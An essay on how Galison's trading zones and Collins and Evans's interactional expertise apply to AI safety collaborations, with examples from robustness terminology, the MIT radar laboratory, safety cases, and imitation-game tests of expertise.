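# Trading zones and interactional expertise in interdisciplinary AI safety work

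## What a trading zone is

A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different concepts and standards of proof cooperate on limited tasks without first agreeing on what their terms mean. The historian of physics Peter Galison, in *Trading Zone*, used the idea to explain how theorists, experimenters and engineers build things together despite disagreeing about much of physics. Sociologists of science later paired it with interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's talk and judgement without the ability to do its work. Both ideas bear on AI safety because the work passes between machine learning researchers, philosophers, economists, computer security specialists, lawyers and policy staff, who share many words but often mean different things by them.

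### The word "robust"

In machine learning, a robust model is roughly one that keeps performing well when its inputs change. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) lists some failures of robustness. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays by picking up on hooks at the edges of the images. Another graded photographs of the eye as well as specialists did, but could not handle many of the badly lit photographs from clinics in Thailand. Coloured patches placed in a scene have disabled part of the vision system of self-driving cars. Researchers tend to study one kind of failure at a time and define "robust" to suit it.

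In an older use of the word, philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. Many climate models include greenhouse gases as a cause of warming, and a philosopher may take that agreement as evidence that the gases do cause it. Machine learning researchers instead test one model on many kinds of data. Freiesleben and Grote observe that when these researchers have several different models, they usually merge them to get better predictions and do not ask what the models have in common.

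A lawyer in Europe who hears "robustness" will think of the EU AI Act, the 2024 law whose Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring or health care, to be accurate, robust and secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that the Act's robustness requirement covers only errors, faults and other accidental disturbances, while resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs, which machine learning researchers call adversarial robustness, falls under cybersecurity. The law also governs whole systems, whereas machine learning research mostly studies models. Lawyers also disagree among themselves about the term. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, uses "robustness" in Article 15 for the ability to keep working as intended when people try to subvert a system's safeguards.

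Suppose a company asks a machine learning researcher, a lawyer and a philosopher to confirm that its system for screening job applicants is robust. The researcher attacks the model with doctored CVs and reports that it held up. The lawyer files the report as evidence of robustness, but on Nolte and colleagues' reading of the law it is evidence of cybersecurity, and nobody has tested the system on ordinary applications with half the fields empty. The philosopher takes "robust" to mean that several independent models agreed about the applicants. All three can sign a statement that the system is robust, even though the company has no evidence of robustness in the sense the law requires.

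The rules do little to catch the mistake. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU AI Act leaves robustness so underspecified that companies cannot tell what they have to demonstrate. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by then defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can guarantee. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) traces a related fault to words that the Act borrows from psychology. A company can satisfy the law by showing that its system behaves consistently, without locking the model version, monitoring the input data for changes, or keeping a way to restore an earlier version.

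Freiesleben and Grote offer a better definition of robustness as a "common language". They define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which may change. Anyone using the definition must also state the domain (how far the modifier may change) and the tolerance (how much the target may move). For the eye clinic, the target might be diagnostic accuracy and the modifier the lighting. The domain would then be a range of lighting conditions, and the tolerance would be the loss of accuracy that doctors would accept. But if professions had to agree on this definition before they could cooperate, they might wait a long time, and according to a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, they may never agree.

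### Incommensurability and Galison's answer

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that when a theory changes, the meanings of its terms change with it, so nobody can fully translate the old theory into the new. He called this incommensurability. He denied that theories share a neutral language of observation, which the logical positivists had hoped earlier in the twentieth century would always let scientists compare one theory with another. In his standard example, a follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein can measure mass in the same way at low speeds, but in his view they are still not measuring the same thing.

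Kuhn had in mind theories that succeed one another. Galison saw that the difficulty of communicating also arises between groups working at the same time. By Kuhn's own tests, theorists and experimenters in physics are separate communities, because they have separate journals and conferences and often disagree about what exists and how to show that it exists. Yet a theorist and an experimenter down the corridor from each other can talk, which Kuhn's reasoning implies they shouldn't be able to do. The professions in AI safety are in the same position, since none of them is about to replace another.

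In the early 1900s, physicists who disagreed about what mass was still agreed on how to test their theories, which is not what Kuhn's picture would lead one to expect. Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein held rival theories of the electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein set that programme aside and began from clocks and rulers. Experimenters were measuring the mass of fast electrons by sending them through electric and magnetic fields and recording their deflection on photographic plates. All four theorists accepted that these measurements could decide between their theories, and Lorentz, on seeing one set of results, said he would have to give up his hypothesis.

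Galison described this using anthropologists' accounts of trade. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly held at a child's baptism received the baptism and would later return to its owner with other notes. The landowners regarded money as ordinary capital. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because the two sides needed to agree only on the exchange. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison calls such agreement "thin", meaning that each side needs to know only as much about the other's reasons as the exchange requires.

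The people vetting the hiring system could similarly write down which disturbances it must withstand and how much loss of accuracy they will accept for each, without settling what "robust" means. Tamponi and colleagues partly do this. They draw on the philosophers' account but organise their own around the questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", which an engineer and a lawyer could each answer without learning any philosophy.

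### The radar laboratory

Galison's fullest example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began work in late 1940 to build radar around a British device for producing microwaves. The founding group worked in room 4-133 and divided itself according to the five main parts of a radar set, so people sat by component, whatever their training. An electrical engineer had a desk beside a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, and a former sound engineer from Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared the display corner with two physicists. One experimental physicist thought this closeness was essential because seminars rarely went into enough detail to be useful and people did not read the written reports.

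Theoretical physicists at first came only as consultants, but they soon became more involved. Radio engineers were used to calculating with resistors, capacitors and other standard components. Those methods fail for microwaves, because their wavelength is about as long as the components and the energy radiates away. Physicists could use Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, to solve for the field inside every pipe and cavity, but this was too slow for designing equipment.

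Julian Schwinger, who worked in the laboratory's theoretical section, first derived rules for practical calculations from Maxwell's equations. As the war went on, he borrowed the idea of the equivalent circuit from the engineers. Engineers already treated a loudspeaker, which is partly mechanical, as if it were a circuit of electrical components that gave the same output for the same input. Schwinger and his co-workers did the same for microwave equipment. They solved the difficult field problem, found a simple circuit that behaved the same way from the outside, and gave it to the engineers, who could then use ordinary algebra.

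Galison argues that the physicists and engineers built a new, limited way of talking that had belonged to neither group, rather than translating the physicists' theory for the engineers. Translation would have needed a matching term already in use among the engineers, and there was none. Voltage and current had no straightforward meaning at microwave frequencies, so the engineers' terms had to change. The physicists' calculations lost much of the theory that had surrounded them, but the physicists did not become engineers.

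### Jargon, pidgin and creole

Galison borrowed his names for these shared languages from linguistics. A jargon is the smallest kind, a few common terms for one particular purpose. A pidgin is a reduced shared vocabulary that works for a few joint tasks and is nobody's native language. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is full enough to train newcomers in and to do all of a field's work. The shared language of microwave electronics became a creole. The laboratory's seminars turned into courses, and after the war students could train in the subject without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers.

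Galison does not claim that every trading zone passes through these stages. Some pidgins that Koreans and English speakers used during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. Biochemistry became a creole, but "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, more or less disappeared. Galison conjectures that a pidgin lasts better when three or more groups contribute to it, because no single group can then easily absorb it back into its own language. If he is right, that is encouraging for AI safety, which has at least six groups. A small shared vocabulary may be all a project needs. An agreed list of tests for a hiring system, for example, can be useful even if it never develops into a field with its own courses.

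### Interactional and contributory expertise

A shared language needs people who can use it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) drew on their own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist who visits a physics laboratory begins with no expertise, but may in time acquire interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to talk usefully with the physicists and analyse what they do without being able to do any physics. Galison interprets this as command of the plainer language that specialists use when they leave out the calculations and the details of equipment, and he insists that this language is not an inferior version of their full technical language. Whether an outsider has mastered it can be tested, as a later section explains.

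Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, with or without formal qualifications. Collins and Evans take their example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl fallout contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field to combine the two bodies of knowledge. That side must then take responsibility for combining them, and the other should have a representative fluent enough to check that this is done honestly. For a lawyer and a machine learning researcher to combine their work, then, at least one of them must become fluent in the other's field.

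### What each profession wants from the others

Machine learning researchers can build and test systems, but they need lawyers to tell them what they must demonstrate, in terms precise enough to test. Lawyers, in turn, need researchers to tell them what can be measured. Article 15 provides for the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Nolte and colleagues wrote partly to help whoever develops them. Philosophers can work out what a word commits people to, but they need real cases, which is why the X-rays and the eye clinic matter to Freiesleben and Grote's argument.

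Economists study how people and firms respond to incentives, so they want to know what a system's training actually rewards. Security specialists start by imagining an attacker and want machine learning researchers to tell them what that attacker could reach or change. Policy staff mostly want an answer by a certain date. These deadlines cause a good deal of friction because, as Collins and Evans point out, politics moves faster than scientists reach agreement. A researcher who declines to comment until the evidence is in may be following the field's standards, but policymakers will decide anyway.

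### Objections

Some critics doubt that there are separate groups to trade, because every field is already a mixture and keeps changing. Galison replies that a group needs only to change slowly compared with what stays the same, much as a university remains the same university after it stops being a seminary. He accepts that the concept is useful only where skills, values and standards of proof tend to occur together, so that one can recognise distinct groups in contact. Lord Kelvin, for example, worked before physics had divided into theorists and experimenters, so it would be a mistake to look for a trading zone between the two halves of his work. Someone setting up an AI safety project should also check that the groups are distinct, since two engineers with different job titles may have the same skills, values and standards of proof.

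Some critics object that the word "trade" implies a market, with money and self-interest. Galison again answers from anthropology. People also exchange things through gifts, barter and circular exchange, and one farming community in Panama found the idea of profit almost incomprehensible. Other critics say that his talk of languages is only a metaphor and that he overlooks equipment. He replies that circuit diagrams and even pieces of apparatus have rules of combination, so there can be pidgins without words. If he is right, a benchmark that engineers and regulators both use could be part of a pidgin as much as any shared term. He prefers the name "boundary object" for an object that stands alone, without such rules, and that several groups use together while understanding it differently.

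A harder objection concerns power. Trade suggests a voluntary bargain between equals, and many collaborations are not like that. Galison responds with the radar example, in which theoretical physicists had far more prestige than radio engineers and controlled the programme, but the engineers' methods still influenced the physicists. After the war Schwinger was working on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, in which nobody could follow processes at arbitrarily high energies in detail. He treated the problem as he had learned to treat microwave equipment, keeping the quantities that experiments measure and putting the rest into a few parameters. This was how he arrived at renormalization, the method that lets the theory give finite predictions, and he acknowledged the debt to his radar work.

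Some linguists have found that when unequal groups form a common language, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened here, with the engineers supplying ways of calculating and the physicists supplying terms, though he does not claim this as a general rule. For comparison, he describes a trade between equals. In 1990 string theorists and mathematicians, neither of whom could follow the other's methods, disagreed about the number of curves of a certain kind on a surface. The string theorists had 317,206,375 and the mathematicians had 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program and arrived at the string theorists' number. At first the two groups had only that number in common, but it led to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes.

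Galison concedes that the idea of a trading zone would fail if one side contributed nothing, but he doubts that such complete domination exists, since even slaveholding societies changed under the influence of the people they enslaved. This seems a sound answer to the objection that unequal groups cannot trade at all, but it is less help to a weaker party that wants a say in what the work is for. The engineers at the radar laboratory influenced Schwinger's methods, but that is no evidence that they could have changed the laboratory's purpose, which the war had already fixed.

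## Identifying what kind of collaboration one has

Before joining an AI safety project, it helps a microbiologist or lawyer to know whether they might end up like the radar engineers, with some influence over its methods but none over its purpose. A classification of trading zones published in 2007 by Collins, Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman can help. They argued that partnerships between fields that develop a shared language, which people often meant by "trading zone", are only one of four kinds.

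### Two axes and four cells

The classification is a table with two axes. One is how far the groups' cultures have merged by the end, and the other is how much the groups are coerced into cooperating.

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language (biochemistry) | Fractionated (a museum and its amateur collectors) |
| Mostly coerced | Subversive (the spread of Microsoft Windows) | Enforced (rowers on a Roman galley) |

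In an inter-language trading zone, two groups build a new language between them and eventually become one community. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, agree that Galison's account of pidgins and creoles suits biochemistry and similar cases, but they regard building a new language as only one of many ways to get past a problem of translation.

In a fractionated zone, the groups keep their own cultures and share only a small part of them. They may use a common object, or members of one group may acquire interactional expertise in the other's field. Galison describes a dispute over the Florida Everglades that seems to fit this type. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values and quarrelled badly in some of their first meetings. They still managed to negotiate over a limited set of recommendations for managing the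 water without having to give up those values.

The galley is the model for an enforced trading zone. A rower needs only enough of the masters' language to follow a few commands, and might not even know that the oar moves a ship. The masters keep their knowledge to themselves and take little interest in the rower's.

Coercion is harder to see in a subversive zone, because nobody has to give an order. One group's way of doing things gradually drives out the alternatives until it seems the only proper one. For example, an office could in principle refuse to use Windows, but not easily once its customers and suppliers had adopted it. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) felt that a venue meant for both AI safety and AI ethics still leaned towards safety, whose groups have "money and presence". That could be the beginning of a subversive zone, or the imbalance could be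 limited to that venue.

A collaboration can also move from one cell to another, and one kind of zone can sit inside another, according to the abstract of the 2007 paper in Cardiff University's *Publications*. For example, an AI company and a university may be willing partners while the workers who label their data don't know what the labels are for.

### Boundary objects

The museum in the table is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea of a boundary object by studying the museum's early years. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded it in 1908 and chose Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell was studying how the environment affects evolution, so he needed many birds and mammals from known places in California. The people who could get them for him included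 amateur collectors and hired hands with no stake in evolutionary theory. Alexander alone contributed over 20,000 specimens.

Grinnell wrote precise rules for collecting, preserving and describing specimens, which museum staff decades later found fussy but still taught. Anyone who followed the rules produced something he could use, whether or not they shared his scientific aims. An amateur might treasure a labelled bird as a record of California's wildlife, and Grinnell could use the same bird as evidence of where a subspecies lived.

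Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as flexible enough to suit each group's needs and robust enough to keep a common identity across groups. They conclude that people can cooperate successfully without consensus. Everyone still has to work to reconcile what the objects mean to the different groups.

They distinguish four types. A repository is an ordered collection, such as a library or a museum, from which each group takes what it wants. An ideal type is a diagram or description vague enough for everybody to adapt. Objects with coincident boundaries have the same outline for everyone but different contents, as when a collector's map of California shows trails and camps while a biologist's map shows zones of wildlife. A standardised form is one that everybody fills in the same way, so that people far from where the information was recorded can still understand it. A public database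 of AI incidents could be a repository, and the report sheet that companies fill in for it could be a standardised form.

A document that passes between departments is not necessarily a boundary object. Collins and colleagues warn that people use the term loosely. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, questioned the term after a year-long ethnographic study of collaborative work, and pointed out that people also use objects to push boundaries. If a legal team circulates a checklist to take over decisions that used to belong to the engineers, the two teams are fighting over the checklist rather than cooperating around it.

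### Ambassadors, recruits and contractors

In 2007, Collins, Evans and Gorman assumed that when groups relied on interactional expertise, every member would learn the other group's language. That would be hard for a machine learning team with a release date. Ten years later, they added four arrangements that require less of most people.

One kind of collaboration relies on an ambassador. Physicists who search for gravitational waves want astronomers to point telescopes at the source of a possible signal, in case it also gives off light or radio waves. The two groups therefore had to agree on rules for joint observation, including how readily the physicists should send out alerts. Some of the physicists spent time among astronomers and astrophysicists, learned how they thought, and then spoke for them at home. In a December 2016 email, one member of the gravitational-wave group agreed with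 colleagues that the astronomers would prefer more alerts to fewer. An ambassador only has to know what the astronomers would think of a proposal. Collins and colleagues distinguish this from translation, which they consider always incomplete and perhaps impossible between very different cultures.

An interpreter, by contrast, works between two groups that may never learn to talk to each other. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who had spent more than thirty years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one, which required them to become fluent in steel-making. Ribeiro argues that the language barrier helped, because the interpreters could keep people with clashing beliefs and customs from confronting each other directly. An ambassador may be tempted to smooth over conflicts in the same way, which is a reason to let the two sides meet without the ambassador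 now and then.

A group can also recruit from the other field. An astrophysicist who joins a gravitational-wave team already knows astrophysics and learns the team's language after arriving, whereas an ambassador goes out to learn something new and brings it back. The recruit supplies referred expertise, as might a philosopher employed by an AI company. Managers rely on it too. Collins and Gary Sanders drew on interviews with two directors of large scientific projects, who had to make technical decisions in sciences where they had never done research, and concluded that the directors managed this through interactional and referred expertise. Among gravitational-wave physicists, both ambassadors and recruits were a temporary solution, since the field has begun to merge with astronomy.

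Buying a specified product, or deliverable, requires the least understanding of any arrangement. A contractor can install a seismometer of a given sensitivity in a given place without knowing that there is a gravitational-wave detector nearby, or that physicists will use the readings to discard data spoiled by tremors. Collins and colleagues put this in the same "enforced" category as the galley. They admit that the comparison is brutal, but in both cases only one side has to understand how the work fits together. Buying a deliverable resembles the service mode, in which one field answers questions set by another.

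The Cardiff sociologists learned the drawbacks of purchasing expertise when they hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments on expertise. They expected the programmers to adjust the program as they came to understand the research, but the firm would do only what the researchers could formally specify in advance, and charged extra for anything else. The researchers eventually employed their own programmer, who joined the team to finish the job. They advise that expertise should be "absorbed" rather than purchased when the buyer cannot fully specify it at the outset.

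This is one anecdote, told by the dissatisfied customer. The firm reasonably did not want to promise unlimited changes for a fixed price, and paying by the day might have avoided some of the trouble. But a programmer who is paid by the day and attends the team's meetings is already partly absorbed into the team.

The last of the four is the multidisciplinary project, in which several suppliers each deliver a part and none of them understands the whole. Collins and colleagues are pessimistic about it. Funders tend to assume the parts will fit together like a jigsaw puzzle, but they hardly ever do, so a manager has to make them fit. That manager would need interactional expertise in every field involved. For a project with lawyers, economists, security specialists and machine learning researchers, that means fluency in four fields, which few people have.

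### Three questions about a project

Nobody can know at the start how far two cultures will merge, so it is easier to ask who has to understand whom. If only the customer has to understand the supplier's work, the customer is buying deliverables. If a few people on one side must be able to speak for the other, the project needs ambassadors or recruits, and they need time to learn. If everyone will do their own part and leave the integration for later, it is worth finding out who will combine the parts. Pohl, Fam and colleagues include a similar question in a framework for interdisciplinary projects, asking what the subcultures are, how they differ, and what basis they have for exchange. They add that members of different subcultures might argue about who has the final say.

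It also matters who can leave. A tenured professor can drop a consultancy, but a junior researcher whose salary comes from the project may be unable to afford to leave, even if formally free to. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López et al., 2013) points out that members of a laboratory must see some benefit in giving their time to a newcomer who knows little of their science. If they see none, they can withdraw by staying polite but never making time.

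The last question is who rewrites the task when it changes. It is probably the most revealing one, because a partnership can look equal until the original plan fails. Under a contract for deliverables, only the customer can change the task, and usually has to pay to do so. *Life in the Trading Zone* describes an interactive marketing organisation where conditions changed quickly. People from different professional communities there made their work visible and legible to one another and kept revising and realigning it, so rewriting the task was part of everyone's job.

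### An invented example

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its next model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous microbe. It pays eight university microbiologists a fixed price per question to write 300 multiple-choice questions in six weeks. The microbiologists are supplying deliverables. They don't need to know how the company will run the test or what score would delay the model's release. Only the company can change the task, though the microbiologists can leave whenever they like.

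The questions arrive on time, and the model answers nearly all of them correctly, which alarms the engineers. Any of the microbiologists could have told them that the questions cover textbook material, and that beginners mostly fail at the bench, where they contaminate their samples without noticing. The engineers didn't ask, because the contract covered only writing the questions, not interpreting the answers. Unlike the Cardiff researchers, who knew what was wrong with their program, these engineers don't know that their test has a problem.

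The company could send one of its engineers to spend three months in a microbiology laboratory. This ambassador could then warn the team that microbiologists would learn little from a high score on textbook questions and would want to know how the model performs when an experiment goes wrong. That would move the project into the fractionated cell. Hiring one of the microbiologists would too, because they could read the model's answers as they came in and replace weak questions without renegotiating anything.

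An outside panel is useful partly because its members can tell the company that its test is worthless, or its model dangerous, without risking their jobs. A company that hires all its experts loses that benefit. Collins and colleagues had no reason to consider this drawback, since they only wanted a working program. The company might do better to hire one microbiologist and keep the other seven outside, with a contractual right to see the results and revise the questions.

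A shared form would also keep the project fractionated and require less learning. For each question, the form could list the laboratory skill tested, the scoring rule, and what a correct answer would imply for the model's release. The microbiologists could treat the set of questions as an inventory of skills, the engineers as data, and the policy staff as evidence for a decision.

Other changes would bring coercion. If the company paid for most of the microbiologists' research, made work on the panel a condition of their next grant and kept the results secret, the panel could no longer freely leave. The project would then be in the enforced cell, even if the task were worded the same way. If funders and journals began to expect scores on the company's test, young microbiologists would learn to write for it and might stop watching beginners at the bench, which is how their teachers judged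 what an untrained person could do. If they did, microbiology would lose its own way of judging the danger, as in a subversive zone, even though no one had forced them. To reach the inter-language cell, the two groups would probably need to work together for years and start training students in methods new to both.

### A proposal to trade around safety cases

Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately setting up a trading zone around safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They made the proposal soon after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities in their models. The researchers complained that the bill gave little guidance on what counted as a hazardous capability.

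The proponents compare AI with nuclear power. Engineers who design a reactor for the American market must show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the regulator publishes guidance on which methods and assumptions they may use. This approach works because nuclear physics is a mature science. AI has no comparable science, and the proponents think companies and governments have made matters worse by favouring applied research with quick results, such as testing only a model's outputs. They want basic researchers, applied researchers and people in governance to trade with one another, with a future safety case as the boundary object.

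Applied researchers would treat the safety case as something to build from tests and measurements, and policymakers would treat it as an element of legislation. Basic researchers would look in it for research problems, much as Louis Pasteur found fundamental questions about microorganisms in practical public health problems. In return, they would supply the theory that applied researchers need to check their assumptions and estimate their uncertainty. The proponents expect some difficulty starting this exchange. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would do, is already about safety, but most applied researchers can't follow it, so somebody would have to write plainer accounts. Physicists and neuroscientists may have useful theories without knowing that anyone in AI safety wants them.

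One reader replied that governments had paid for radar, the proposal's main example, to win a war, and asked whether safe advanced AI might need "big science" on a similar scale. The hesitant answer was more optimistic about a world in which expert communities coordinate on a large scale, but left open how governments, companies and universities should relate to one another. The proponents concede that scholars normally use the idea of a trading zone to analyse collaborations, not to design them, and that nobody can yet make a robust safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

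That last concession complicates the comparison with other boundary objects. Grinnell's collectors had birds to label and could start at once. Researchers who organise around an argument that nobody can yet make may each imagine a different one. It might be wiser to start with a safety case for a modest system, which people could write and criticise, and to settle early who may revise it. If the law came to require safety cases, that would also change who can leave, because companies would have to take part while basic researchers could still go back to their own problems.

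### Where the categories run together

The vertical axis of the table is supposed to measure coercion, but Collins and colleagues place paid contractors in the coerced row because contractors need not understand what their work is for. The seismometer installer can turn down the job even without knowing its purpose, and a rower who understood navigation would still be in chains. Anyone using the table should therefore judge separately how much each side understands and how free it is to refuse.

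Coercion can also come from outside the partnership, and the table has no separate place for it. Galison observes that war, economic pressure or a natural disaster can drive groups into exchange, as war did at the radar laboratory. The physicists' control of the programme suggests the lower row of the table, but the war put pressure on both groups, and the creole they developed suggests the inter-language cell. Similarly, a company and its outside auditors who are both rushing to meet a regulator's deadline are in a different position from auditors whom the company is rushing.

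The arrangements that keep cultures separate are also hard to tell apart in practice. Gorman and colleagues describe how Shannon Conley, a political scientist, joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver whose members at first feared that she had come to dig up dirt on them. She learned to carry out a polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, so well that a postdoctoral researcher photographed her result as a model for others. She later taught the technique to a student from another laboratory, and the postdoctoral researcher learned some sociology from her. Conley brought expertise from her own field, as a recruit does, and learned the language of another, as an ambassador does. She also gained a little contributory expertise in genetics, which neither role allows for.

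Even the line between the two columns is open to dispute. Galison treats boundary objects and interactional expertise as limiting cases of a trading language. For him, a boundary object is like a snapshot of the language's vocabulary without its grammar, and interactional expertise is a kind of spoken pidgin. On this view, safety cases would be boundary objects only as long as each group took what it needed from them and ignored how the parts fitted together. If engineers and regulators both learned the rules by which evidence supports a claim, and could use them to criticise each other's arguments, they would be speaking a pidgin.

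## Acquiring and testing fluency in another field

A company that sends an engineer to spend three months with microbiologists will want to know whether the engineer has learned to judge as they do or has only picked up some vocabulary. Even the engineer may not know. Harry Collins, the sociologist who coined "interactional expertise", spent far longer with physicists who search for gravitational waves, and then let them test how much he had learned.

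### Learning by talking

Collins began visiting laboratories and interviewing physicists in 1972 for his doctorate, but he became fluent later. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes ten years from the mid-1990s in which he travelled to nearly all the physicists' conferences and workshops and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector.

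Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, summarise the stages such a learner goes through. At first the learner interviews the specialists. The interviews become discussions and then ordinary conversation. Eventually the specialists take the learner's criticisms seriously and want to hear what the learner knows about other people in the field.

The last stage is demanding, as an argument between Collins and Barry Barish in 2000 shows. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of it. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins argued the case of a disaffected scientist on the project, who thought that nobody yet understood the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough. Barish replied that the prototype was already almost quiet enough, and that making the arms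 a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

Collins responded by asking whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector that the large machines would need. It had not, so he suggested that the new configuration might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but regarded such noise as a problem that hard work could solve, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins didn't win the argument, and he accepted that the decision was Barish's. Still, someone who had merely followed Barish's explanation would not have known to ask about power recycling.

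### The ladder of expertise

Collins and Evans place this kind of fluency on a scale with five levels. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", a stock of isolated facts. The second is popular understanding, which, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, comes from serious journalism and popular books. The third is primary-source knowledge, which comes from reading research papers. Interactional expertise is fourth and contributory expertise fifth, and each level includes the ones below it. Anyone with a good library can reach the first three levels alone. The top two require tacit knowledge, which specialists don't write down and newcomers pick up only by spending time with them.

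A policy analyst who knows only a model's score on a famous test would be on the bottom rung in model evaluation, the work of measuring what AI models can do and what harm they might cause. Reading newspaper accounts of how companies test their models would take the analyst to the second rung, and reading the companies' technical reports to the third. To reach the fourth, the analyst would have to sit with evaluators while they argued about whether a result was real. The fifth would require running evaluations. A course would not be a shortcut if Collins and Evans are right that classrooms teach people to talk about science as it is taught there, which differs from science at the frontier.

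The step from the third rung to the fourth is easy to overlook because published papers look authoritative. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about it and found that none of them had read it. Specialists ignored the paper because Weber had lost so much credibility, but an outsider could not have known that from reading it.

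Mistakes of this kind can be dangerous. In his slides, Collins, of the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, quotes a 1999 speech in which President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug for HIV. Mbeki decided against giving antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. Two well-known scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate, supported him, but Collins and Evans regard their expertise as out of date.

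### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, a variant of Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, set out how it works:

1. Three people sit apart. The judge and one of the other two belong to the group in question. The third person, the pretender, does not, but claims to.
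2. The judge types questions, usually six to eight, and receives an answer to each from both of the others.
3. The judge decides which of them is the pretender, and records how confident the decision is and the reasons for it.

The experimenters repeat this with other players and then calculate an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all verdicts

Undecided judges count only in the total. Suppose ten evaluators judge a game in which a policy analyst pretends to be an evaluator. Six identify the analyst, two choose the wrong person and two can't decide. The ratio is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the judges always identified the pretender, and a ratio near 0 would mean that they did no better than guessing. If the ratio is negative, the pretender was more convincing than the real evaluator.

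Collins and Evans first tried the imitation game on colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, so they should be able to talk as if they saw it normally. People with normal vision have heard much less about being colour-blind. People with perfect pitch have likewise grown up among people without it. In each experiment, outsiders pretended to belong to the small group and its members judged them, then the two groups swapped roles. Collins and Evans later did the same with people who had been blind from an early age.

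| Small group | Outsiders pretend to belong to it | Its members pretend to be outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Blind people | 0.86 | 0.13 |

In the experiment with blind people, right verdicts exceeded wrong ones by 12 out of 14 when sighted people pretended to be blind, but by only 7 out of 56 when blind people pretended to be sighted. Colour-blind people, who lack a common ability, and people with perfect pitch, who have an extra one, also passed as outsiders more easily than outsiders passed as them. People's past social contact therefore predicted their success better than what they could see or hear did. The exact figures are less certain, partly because some people played more than one role and, as Arsal and colleagues point out, the analysis treated their results as independent.

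### Passing as a physicist

In Collins's first test, a gravitational-wave physicist asked him and another physicist seven technical questions. One was whether a bar-shaped detector would keep ringing, and the mirrors of a laser detector keep swinging, after a wave had passed. (The bar would, but the mirrors wouldn't.) Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. Seven could not tell which, and two took Collins for the physicist. That gives a ratio of (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22. Evans, who knew a good deal about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists, failed the test.

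The rules helped Collins because the questioner could not ask for mathematics or for personal details such as who had supervised his doctorate, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test is also weak evidence for a general theory, since it produced nine verdicts on one person, who had invented the concept being tested.

A second test, in 2015, is more informative because it included other people for comparison. A physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, which were answered by Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked each answer from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), so the highest possible total was 32. The gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25.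 The astronomers and astrophysicists, one of whom had been hearing talks on gravitational waves for years, averaged only 19, hardly better than the social scientists' 17. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who has never worked on evaluation may know less about it than colleagues assume.

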